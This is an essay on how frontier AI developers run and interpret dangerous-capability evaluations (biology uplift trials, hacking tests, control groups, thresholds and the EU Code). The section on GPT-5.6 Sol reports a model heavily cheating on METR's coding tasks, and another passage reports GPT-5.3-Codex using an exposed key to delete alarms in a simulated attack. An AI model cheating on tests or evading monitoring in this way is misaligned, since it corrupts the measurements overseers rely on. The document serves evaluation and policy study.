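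OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings in its own products, because those best match real use. This is persuasive for a model that people will mostly use through those products. But it lets the developer choose the settings, and the developer's incentives depend on the test. OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, so when Sol did badly, it investigated and found two bad settings. A developer whose model scored surprisingly low on a weapons test would have less reason to investigate.

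I think a standard for dangerous capabilities should require tests with both a common harness and the developer's own, and count the higher score. The common harness would set a minimum that the developer couldn't lower, and the developer's harness could only raise the result. ARC Prize already plans to publish both scores, clearly labeled, to answer two different questions, but a regulator applying a threshold mainly needs to know the most a model can do.

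The extra cost looks manageable for hacking tests. AISI's suite has 71 short tasks, so running each one five times at $10 a run would cost about $3,550. Newer models may cost more per run, and a thorough assessment would repeat the tests at several budgets to see whether the score was still rising. Even so, computing would be a small expense for a company that can train such a model.

Outsiders may be able to get a score higher than either of these two. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 without a harness built by Nvidia and cleared every level with it. Calder would also have little reason to build an excellent second harness for a test it hopes its model will fail. A regulator could at least require the test to use the harness Calder sells to customers, since Calder has strong commercial reasons to make that one good and anyone with an account can check how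 well it works.

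## Which humans and control groups a model is compared with

Even with the best harness, Calder could reach a different verdict on Wren by comparing it with doctoral students instead of virologists. The choice of comparison group matters even more in an uplift study, because the result is calculated partly from how well people perform without the model.

### Ratios and differences

If a fraction m of participants succeed with the model and a fraction c of the control group succeed without it, testers can express uplift as the ratio m/c or the difference m − c.

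If 60% succeed with Wren and 25% without it, the ratio is 2.4 and the difference is 35 points. If Calder then gives the control group a better library and 40% of them succeed, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the difference to 20 points, although the people using Wren did exactly as well as before. A framework that requires extra safeguards at twofold uplift would require them after the first study but not after the second, because the ratio drops below two once more than 30% of the control group succeed.

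The ratio also cannot exceed 1/c, because no success rate can exceed 100%. If 80% of the control group succeed, even a perfect model could produce an uplift of only 1.25, so no result could cross a twofold threshold.

Ratios are still useful because an attack has several stages. Suppose Wren raises the share of people who produce a workable plan from 25% to 60%, and 10% of people with a workable plan can carry it out, with or without Wren. Overall success rises from 2.5% to 6%. The ratio is still 2.4, but the difference has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 3.5. A ratio measured at one stage can therefore hold for the whole attack if the model doesn't affect the other stages. But the difference is a better measure of the harm. If 1,000 people tried, 35 more of them would succeed, whereas a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would add only two successes, even though the ratio is larger. Readers can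 calculate either measure if a report gives both success rates.

### Similar models, very different uplift

Three studies of models from around mid-2025 show how much the design of a study can matter.

To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

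*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems done at a computer, with or without access to models from several companies.

The third study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, took place in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

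| Study and task | With models | Without models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: computer-based problems | — | — | 4.16 |
| Anthropic: written plan, Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 25% | 2.53 |
| Anthropic: written plan, Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 25% | 1.70 |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The studies used overlapping sets of models, so differences between models are unlikely to explain the range from 0.79 to 4.16. Each figure has wide uncertainty, but a developer that could choose among these study designs would have a lot of influence over the result.

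The ratios also measure slightly different things. Anthropic's percentages are average marks on a grading scheme, whereas Hong and colleagues counted the people who finished. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made critical failures, so if Anthropic had counted only plans without any, both groups would have scored zero and there would have been no ratio to report.

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8 and significantly higher at 5 or above. The group using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% and the control group 25%. If the control group had averaged 22%, the uplift would have been almost 2.9, above the lower limit. With a control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, so the trial could not have reached the upper limit. Anthropic decided that the measured uplift of 2.53 was too close to the lower limit to rule out the danger, and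 released the model with stricter safeguards. A developer that applied the 2.8 limit mechanically could have reported the same trial as a pass.

### Novices and experts

The right participants for a test depend on whom the threshold covers. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. But for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA.

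It is hard to predict whether experts will show more uplift than novices. Experts know more to begin with, which leaves the model less to add, but they are also better at catching its mistakes. In the laboratory trial, models often gave novices wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The novices with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials about equally often. Anthropic similarly noticed that, among people trying to get dangerous help from Claude Mythos 5.1, those who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while the others carried them forward.

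Hong and colleagues checked whether earlier experience in biology changed how much models helped people with the cell-growing task, and found no significant effect. But nobody in their trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, so the result provides little evidence about experts.

Studies also use "novice" for people with different backgrounds. Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston through universities, social media and community events. About 81% of their participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for the written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds for the programming tasks. A philosophy graduate with a search engine will probably get fewer virology questions right than a biology student, which allows a larger ratio between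 scores with and without a model.

Pay affects how hard people try. Participants in the laboratory trial received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used written questions, were hourly staff who received no reward for good answers. The researchers thought this would guard against cheating, since the control group gained nothing by secretly using a model. But it also gave people little reason to persist with a hard question. Reading papers for hours takes more effort than asking a model, so weak incentives may hold back the control group more and make uplift look larger. A real attacker is likely to be more determined than either group.

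Participants' skill with AI models also affects the measured uplift. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, which should have increased their uplift. Even so, the models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training with models before the random assignment, but 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A developer can get a low figure by recruiting people who have barely used a model. To measure the worst case, it should train participants thoroughly or pair them with someone who knows the model well.

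### Time and the control group's resources

The length of a trial can affect the measured gap between groups, because both may fail if they have too little time and the control group may catch up if it has plenty. In the laboratory trial, participants with models grew cells about six days sooner on average than the control group. If the trial had stopped partway through, the gap might have looked larger than it did after eight weeks.

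Comparisons between trials can mislead for the same reason. In Anthropic's virus protocol trials, participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Both groups had 16 hours to work, but the earlier group could spread them over four days instead of three. Each group had only ten people, so chance may also explain why the newer model seemed to help less.

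Comparisons between novices and experts are also hard to interpret when the two groups have different amounts of time. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not models or colleagues, while the novices had what the researchers call ample time. The result therefore doesn't establish that novices with models would beat experts who had the same amount of time.

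"Internet only" can mean several things. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging as well as AI models and AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions. Preventing contact with other people kept the two groups comparable, because a stranger's help could have distorted either group's results. But a real novice without AI can ask people for help, so the control group may have done worse than such a novice would. It is unclear how much this changed the ratio between the groups' results, since the same limits on contact applied to the group with models.

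Testers can also shrink the measured uplift by giving both groups a valuable resource. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups received the scientific paper that described the method they needed. The researchers acknowledge that this probably reduced the measured uplift, because a model could have helped participants find the right paper. A developer that handed out such papers could correctly say that it was being fair to the control group.

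The control group may also use AI in secret, which makes uplift look smaller. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' control group admitted to occasional use, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tracked all use of models on their own platform but could not rule out that participants used other models elsewhere.

### Plans on paper and work at the bench

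Laboratory work is closer to the real danger, but its results can be hard to interpret when a task is too difficult for almost everyone, because the comparison then depends on a handful of people. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group to complete the core tasks. Only five of the 76 did, compared with four of the 77 people with models. If two people in the control group had succeeded rather than five, the ratio of the model group's success rate to the control group's would have been almost 2.0 instead of 0.79.

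An easy task causes the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants and fairly basic protocols. The company saw no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. Reporting either trial as "no uplift" without the control group's success rate would mislead readers.

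Measures of partial progress avoid some of this. In the laboratory trial, a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a small loss or a substantial gain. This analysis is a sensible way to use sparse data, but it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

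The gap between written and practical results has two possible explanations. Written tests may exaggerate the danger, because people don't learn to handle cells from a good plan. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Alternatively, the trial may understate what people with more practice using models could do. Hong and colleagues consider both possible and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also note that they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

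Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing tests didn't provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests were limited in what they could show. It predicted that answering the most sceptical critics would require studies of physical work. Hong and colleagues have since run such a study, and its results favour the sceptics for the models of 2025, but they can't show what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

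### The virologists' 22.1%

Most assessments compare a model's score with a human baseline and have no control group. The best-known baseline in biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic reports that experts averaged 22.1% on the test, and it treats a model that matches this score as having reached the threshold.

Strict marking helps explain why the experts averaged only 22.1%. Each question lists several statements, and a participant must select all the correct ones and none of the others. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74^5). A model that scored 58% would need to judge about 90% of the statements correctly. Its score would be 2.6 times the experts' on whole questions, but only 1.2 times theirs on single statements.

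The format also affects the odds of a lucky guess. A random guess is right one time in 32 on a set of five true-or-false statements, but one time in five on a question with one correct option out of five. According to Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind used a single-choice version of SecureBio's virology questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts' 22.1% would be the wrong comparison for that version. A developer that uses only some of the questions also needs a different baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the questions with images and compares the model with the experts' score on the remaining text questions, which was 21.1% and so close to the original baseline.

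Some features of the baseline favour the experts. Anthropic notes that they answered questions within their own speciality, which few virologists could do across the whole test. But the time limit and the ban on consulting colleagues worked against the experts.

A developer can also compare its model with the average expert, a high percentile of experts or the best expert. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a biological design task that 57 people from the top of the American job market had attempted. It set one threshold at their 75th percentile and another at the best performer's level, and the model passed only the first. Anthropic published both results, but a developer that had set only one threshold would have had only a pass or only a fail to report.

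The best expert's score can be an unreliable standard when experts answer different numbers of questions. SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test. On its test of rare biological knowledge, the later GPT-5.5 checkpoint beat every expert but one, who had answered two questions. Someone with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get both right a quarter of the time.

Sometimes a model is compared with only an estimate of human performance. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on creative biology questions, the SecureBio researchers who wrote the questions could only estimate that experts would score about 10%. The model averaged 45%, which would have beaten even a 30% baseline, but expert performance had not been measured.

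### A world without AI, or today's world

A control group without AI shows how much a model adds to what people could do without such models. If the control group can use models that are already public, the study shows only how much the new model adds to those. Testers may prefer either comparison, but only the first gives a baseline that does not change as models improve.

The table follows an imaginary series of models, each of which makes people 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before.

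| Participants have | Success rate | Uplift over no AI | Uplift over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | — | — |
| Model 1 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 | 22.5% | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Model 3 | 34% | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Model 4 | 51% | 5.1 | 1.5 |

If safeguards are required once a model doubles the success rate of a control group without AI, the developer must add them from Model 2 onwards. If the control group always uses the previous model, the threshold is never reached, even though success has risen fivefold. This can happen without any manipulation, and frequent releases make it more likely because each model then improves less on the one before.

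In Anthropic's trials, the uplift compared with internet access alone was 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. If the two rounds of testing are comparable, giving the control group Sonnet 3.7 would have reduced the uplift of Opus 4 to about 1.65, far below the limit of 2.8. Anthropic avoided this by measuring success against what people could achieve with the "tools available in 2023".

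The argument for including public models in the baseline is that withholding a new model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, each can point to the others' models, and the danger grows without any model crossing a threshold. The case for adjusting the baseline is stronger for models with published weights, because their developers can't withdraw them.

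Developers must also choose which version of the older model the control group gets. If Calder gives the control group an older helpful-only model that the public can't obtain, it will understate what Wren adds to what people can already use. If the older model refuses most requests while Wren refuses none, the study measures the effect of removing refusals as well as that of a better model.

Anthropic's practice has become more mixed, combining control groups with an absolute standard. Its virus protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview had groups with the internet alone, with Claude Opus 4.6 and with the new model. Anthropic judged the result by whether participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. Those with the new model averaged 4.3. This kind of standard stays the same between trials, and a developer can't change the result by choosing a different control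 group, though the result still depends on who takes part.

In a second trial, ten biologists used the same model to construct catastrophic scenarios. A plan counted as notable only if experts judged that it was credible and that the model had contributed substantially. The results also had to be distinguishable from those of earlier models, which made the standard depend on what the company had released before. This last condition did not decide the outcome, because no plan met the other conditions.

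An exercise testing Claude Mythos 5.1 had no control group working without the model. Five teams used it to plan a defence against an engineered crop pathogen, two with specialists in plant disease and three with general microbiologists. Anthropic wanted to find out whether the model could replace specialist knowledge, and the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, which is useful evidence that it can replace some. Without a control group, the exercise can't measure how much the model helped, though seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it impossible without the model.

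A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the virologists' 22.1% by the time Anthropic tested Opus 4, and the company considered the test saturated. It kept the same bar in September 2026, when Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Passing it still shows that a model outperforms the average expert, but no longer distinguishes new models from one another. Control groups without AI will also become harder to recruit and less typical. If people lose practice at searching without a model, the control group will do worse, and measured uplift will rise even if the models stay the same.

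### Rules for the comparison

The EU Code leaves most of these choices to the developer. It calls for comparisons with human baselines only "where applicable", and doesn't specify whether the participants should be novices or experts, how much they should be paid, or whether the control group may use older models. The AI Office could object to an unsuitable comparison under the Code's external validity requirement, but it would first need to know how the developer made the comparison.

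*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. Under the standard, a developer without a baseline should explain why a human comparison would be unsuitable or impractical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

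The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found an uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, so many developers had no control group to describe. Requiring every developer to run such trials would be expensive, and requiring only disclosure would let each developer choose its own control group.

A regulator could take that choice away by running the control group itself. People in a control group never use the new model, so the regulator could recruit them, set the task and record their success rate before the developer finishes training the model. Several developers could then use the same figure, which would reduce the cost for each. But participants would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups. If Calder gave its own participants an extra day or recruited more experienced people, the resulting improvement would look like uplift from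 the model, while less time or weaker participants would hide uplift. To prevent this, the regulator would have to randomly assign people from one pool to both groups, or at least require the same recruitment, pay, training and working hours for everyone.

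## How results near a threshold are read

A fair control group gives a regulator a figure it can trust, but the developer usually still decides what that figure means for the model. When the result is near a threshold, the developer can often defend either conclusion about whether the model has crossed it.

### Thresholds in words, tests in numbers

Calder's framework uses a simple threshold, a test score of 60%, but most real frameworks describe a danger in words. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model has "High" hacking capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI uses three proxies: hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks.

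All three tests are easier than the real-world tasks they represent. The simulated networks, for example, are tidier and less well defended than the targets in the definition. OpenAI therefore regards strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for classifying a model as High.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI says its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough. On the web application test, which OpenAI associates with consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. The test has 34 challenges, each run three times, so the gap is about three runs in 102, which chance could easily produce. The gap was clearer on the simulated networks, where the new model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one in eight. But when Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on another set of multi-stage attacks,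 the model solved none.

When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they can't hide a capability. With its four refusals counted this way, Wren would have scored 26 of 40, or 65%, and crossed Calder's threshold.

### Nine successes in twenty tasks

Suppose a threshold is a 50% success rate on hacking tasks, and a model solves nine out of 20. Its score is 45%, but 20 tasks are a small sample. The 95% interval, a standard range for the true success rate, runs from about 26% to 66%, so the model could be well below or well above the threshold.

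When the evidence is inconclusive, what the developer should do depends on the burden of proof. Under a rule that uses the point estimate (the single best guess, 45%), the model has not crossed the threshold. The result is the same under a rule that requires proof of danger, because the interval does not lie entirely above 50%. Under a rule that requires proof of safety, the developer must treat the model as having crossed, because the interval does not lie entirely below 50%.

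The table shows how often each rule would be wrong about two hypothetical models. One would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run and needs safeguards, while the other would solve 40% and does not need them.

| Rule | Successes out of 20 that count as crossing | Chance of missing the 60% model | Chance of a false alarm for the 40% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 10 or more | 13% | 24% |
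| Proof of danger | 15 or more | 87% | 0.2% |
| Proof of safety | 6 or more | 0.2% | 87% |

If a model succeeds on six to 14 of the 20 tasks, the result depends on where the burden of proof lies. Lengthening the test to 400 tasks would reduce the proof-of-safety rule's false alarm rate for the 40% model to about 2%. But a model that kept scoring 45% would need about 385 tasks before its interval fell entirely below 50%, and AISI's hacking suite has only 71 short tasks. Repeating the same 20 tasks would reduce the effect of luck on the score, but would not make the tasks more representative of hacking in general.

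The interval also accounts only for chance, not for flaws in the test, such as a scaffold that discards the model's memory or tasks that have little to do with real attacks.

### When developers cannot rule a threshold out

In several prominent cases, developers have required themselves to prove that a model is safe. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, which was close to the company's limit. It also found that the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the tests that mattered most. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and applied them without deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

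Anthropic said it also used the safeguards early so that it could improve them before a model definitely needed them. It could still remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about hacking. It had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" but below High, and expected its models to cross that threshold soon. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three proxies, OpenAI treated it as High despite having no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

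The same question arose with GPT-6 Astra at the next threshold up, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical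 capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that its model Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. According to Fortune (2026), Astra was the first Critical model OpenAI planned to release.

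Even with this evidence, OpenAI had to judge whether the definition was met. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert-led tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two systems were not "many". OpenAI took the cautious view, although the label required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

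| Model and threshold | What the developer said about the evidence | How it treated the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biological and other mass-casualty weapons | Could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards | As if it had crossed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in hacking | Not definitive | As if it had crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5, known weapons | Hard to be fully confident either way | As if it had crossed |
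| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | Much less clear than for earlier models | As not having crossed, but with new filters on the public version |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in hacking, 7 August | Could not rule it out | Paused some work and tightened security |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in hacking, 1 September | Enough to conclude that it had crossed | As having crossed |

### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

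In June 2026, Anthropic read two uncertain results for Claude Mythos 5 in opposite ways. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed this threshold, so it applied the corresponding safeguards. The higher threshold concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whose absence now holds back a well-resourced team. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, though it called the judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

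The strongest piece of evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from a crop-defence exercise similar to the one Anthropic later ran with Mythos 5.1. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with someone skilled in using AI models. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat every specialist pair. If all six pairs had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five, so the ranking doesn't show that they were better. But it fits Anthropic's view that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools, and the pairs did it in 16 hours.

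Anthropic found Mythos 5 weak at coming up with new ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. Five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. The company concluded that the model could not replace most forms of world-class expertise, though it thought the model might already replace top experts in a few areas. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success.

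The verdict therefore depended on the wording of the threshold and on the burden of proof. If the threshold had been a material increase in an expert team's chance of success, Mythos 5 would have crossed it by Anthropic's own account. The 2025 rule covered any model not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold, and Mythos 5 would very likely have received the higher classification under it, but by June 2026 Anthropic was using a later version of its policy.

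Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but still restricted access to its biological capabilities. It added new filters for advanced biology to Claude Fable 5, the public version of the model, and gave only vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities. But it kept its existing security for the weights, while acknowledging that a determined state attacker could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model. In September, Anthropic concluded with "some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either.

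Anthropic's judgement about known weapons was more cautious than one based on scores alone would have been. On two long virology tasks, it considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic looked at the answers and found that Mythos 5 wrote less and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. It concluded that the model had not become less capable, though a rule based only on the score would have recorded an improvement in safety.

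### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, ranging from a few minutes of human work to a full day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness, and the time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

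| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. If a framework set its threshold at a 40-hour working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Leaving out the cheating runs is not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

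METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring software work, since a program that passes its tests by stealing the answers is useless. In a hacking test, the same behaviour can be a sign of danger. During one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms and lost. It then found a key in a log that the testers had left exposed by mistake, used it to delete the alarms, and finished the exercise. OpenAI fixed the mistake and recorded the scenario as a failure, but described the model's actions as realistic tradecraft. A standard would have to define cheating separately for each danger.

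METR considered none of its three figures robust, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Using this evidence was probably better than choosing one of the three figures, but it made an outside assessment depend partly on the developer's own results.

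### Asking the staff

When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer show how far the model is from a higher threshold, so developers need other evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, according to a passage quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

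Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any probability below 50%, so even if all 16 people had chosen it, they could have meant 1% or 49%. The survey's title named the safety level the survey was meant to rule out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards low answers.

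Five of the 16 respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction.

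Employees have useful evidence, because they use a model on real work and see failures that a test would miss. But METR's own controlled trials of how AI affects programmers led it to doubt that employees could give calibrated answers. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers completely, for instance if people chose the direction and models did everything else. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, such as METR's own tests and the model's months in public use. It recommended surveying more people with neutral wording and adding an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

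For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave more kinds of evidence. Despite extensive internal use, the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and the company listed specific ways the model fell short of them. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. It said METR's tests of the model supported its conclusion.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

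A developer may also have to interpret its own framework. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking, its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model misbehaving inside the company, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of releasing the model without these safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so releasing the model without required safeguards would break the law.

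OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In the system card, it had called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

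The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on proxies. CAISI had seen the model make progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours of analysis, which suggests some autonomy. Irregular found that the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, which suggests the opposite. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, which it said would not be adequate as a full safeguard.

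Even if OpenAI's reading of the framework is right, the company applied different burdens of proof to the two conditions. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but it didn't assume long-range autonomy, which its tests couldn't reliably rule out either. If it had assumed both, the model would have needed the safeguards. There may be good reasons to be stricter about one condition than the other, but OpenAI gives none in the system card. A decision rule written before the tests could have settled how to treat each condition.

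### The EU Code's safety margin and justification

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* puts the burden of proof on the developer, who may proceed only after determining that the risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers that are measurable and based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also apply a safety margin when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to take into account three kinds of uncertainty:

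- the danger itself, such as improvements in the model after the test
- the assessment, including weak elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past
- the safeguards, which attackers may get around

The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, but Calder could estimate it. One run of its 40-question test has a standard deviation of 6 points, so the average of ten runs could be off by about 3.7 points at the usual 95% limit (1.96 × 6/√10). Suppose Calder expects late training to add 3 points and thinks a better scaffold could add 6. Both would raise the score, so it makes sense to add them to the random error, which gives a margin of about 13 points. With a threshold of 60%, extra safeguards would then begin at about 47%. Calder's actual margin is five points, only slightly more than the random error alone.

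The Code's reference to past accuracy could make the choice of margin less of a guess. If retests of Calder's previous models had scored an average of 8 points higher than the original tests, Calder would have trouble defending a margin of 5 points.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer's report to the AI Office to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and how the developer decided to proceed. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. This last requirement may be the most useful, because the AI Office can later check whether those conditions have occurred. For example, Calder might write that its conclusion holds unless someone builds a scaffold that raises Wren's score by more than 6 points. If a customer did so in June, Calder could no longer rely on its spring report.

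Testers in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 complained that the model invented citations and lost track of constraints in long sessions. Anthropic expects that better prompting and software could reduce both problems. An argument that relied on those weaknesses would no longer hold once someone had fixed them.

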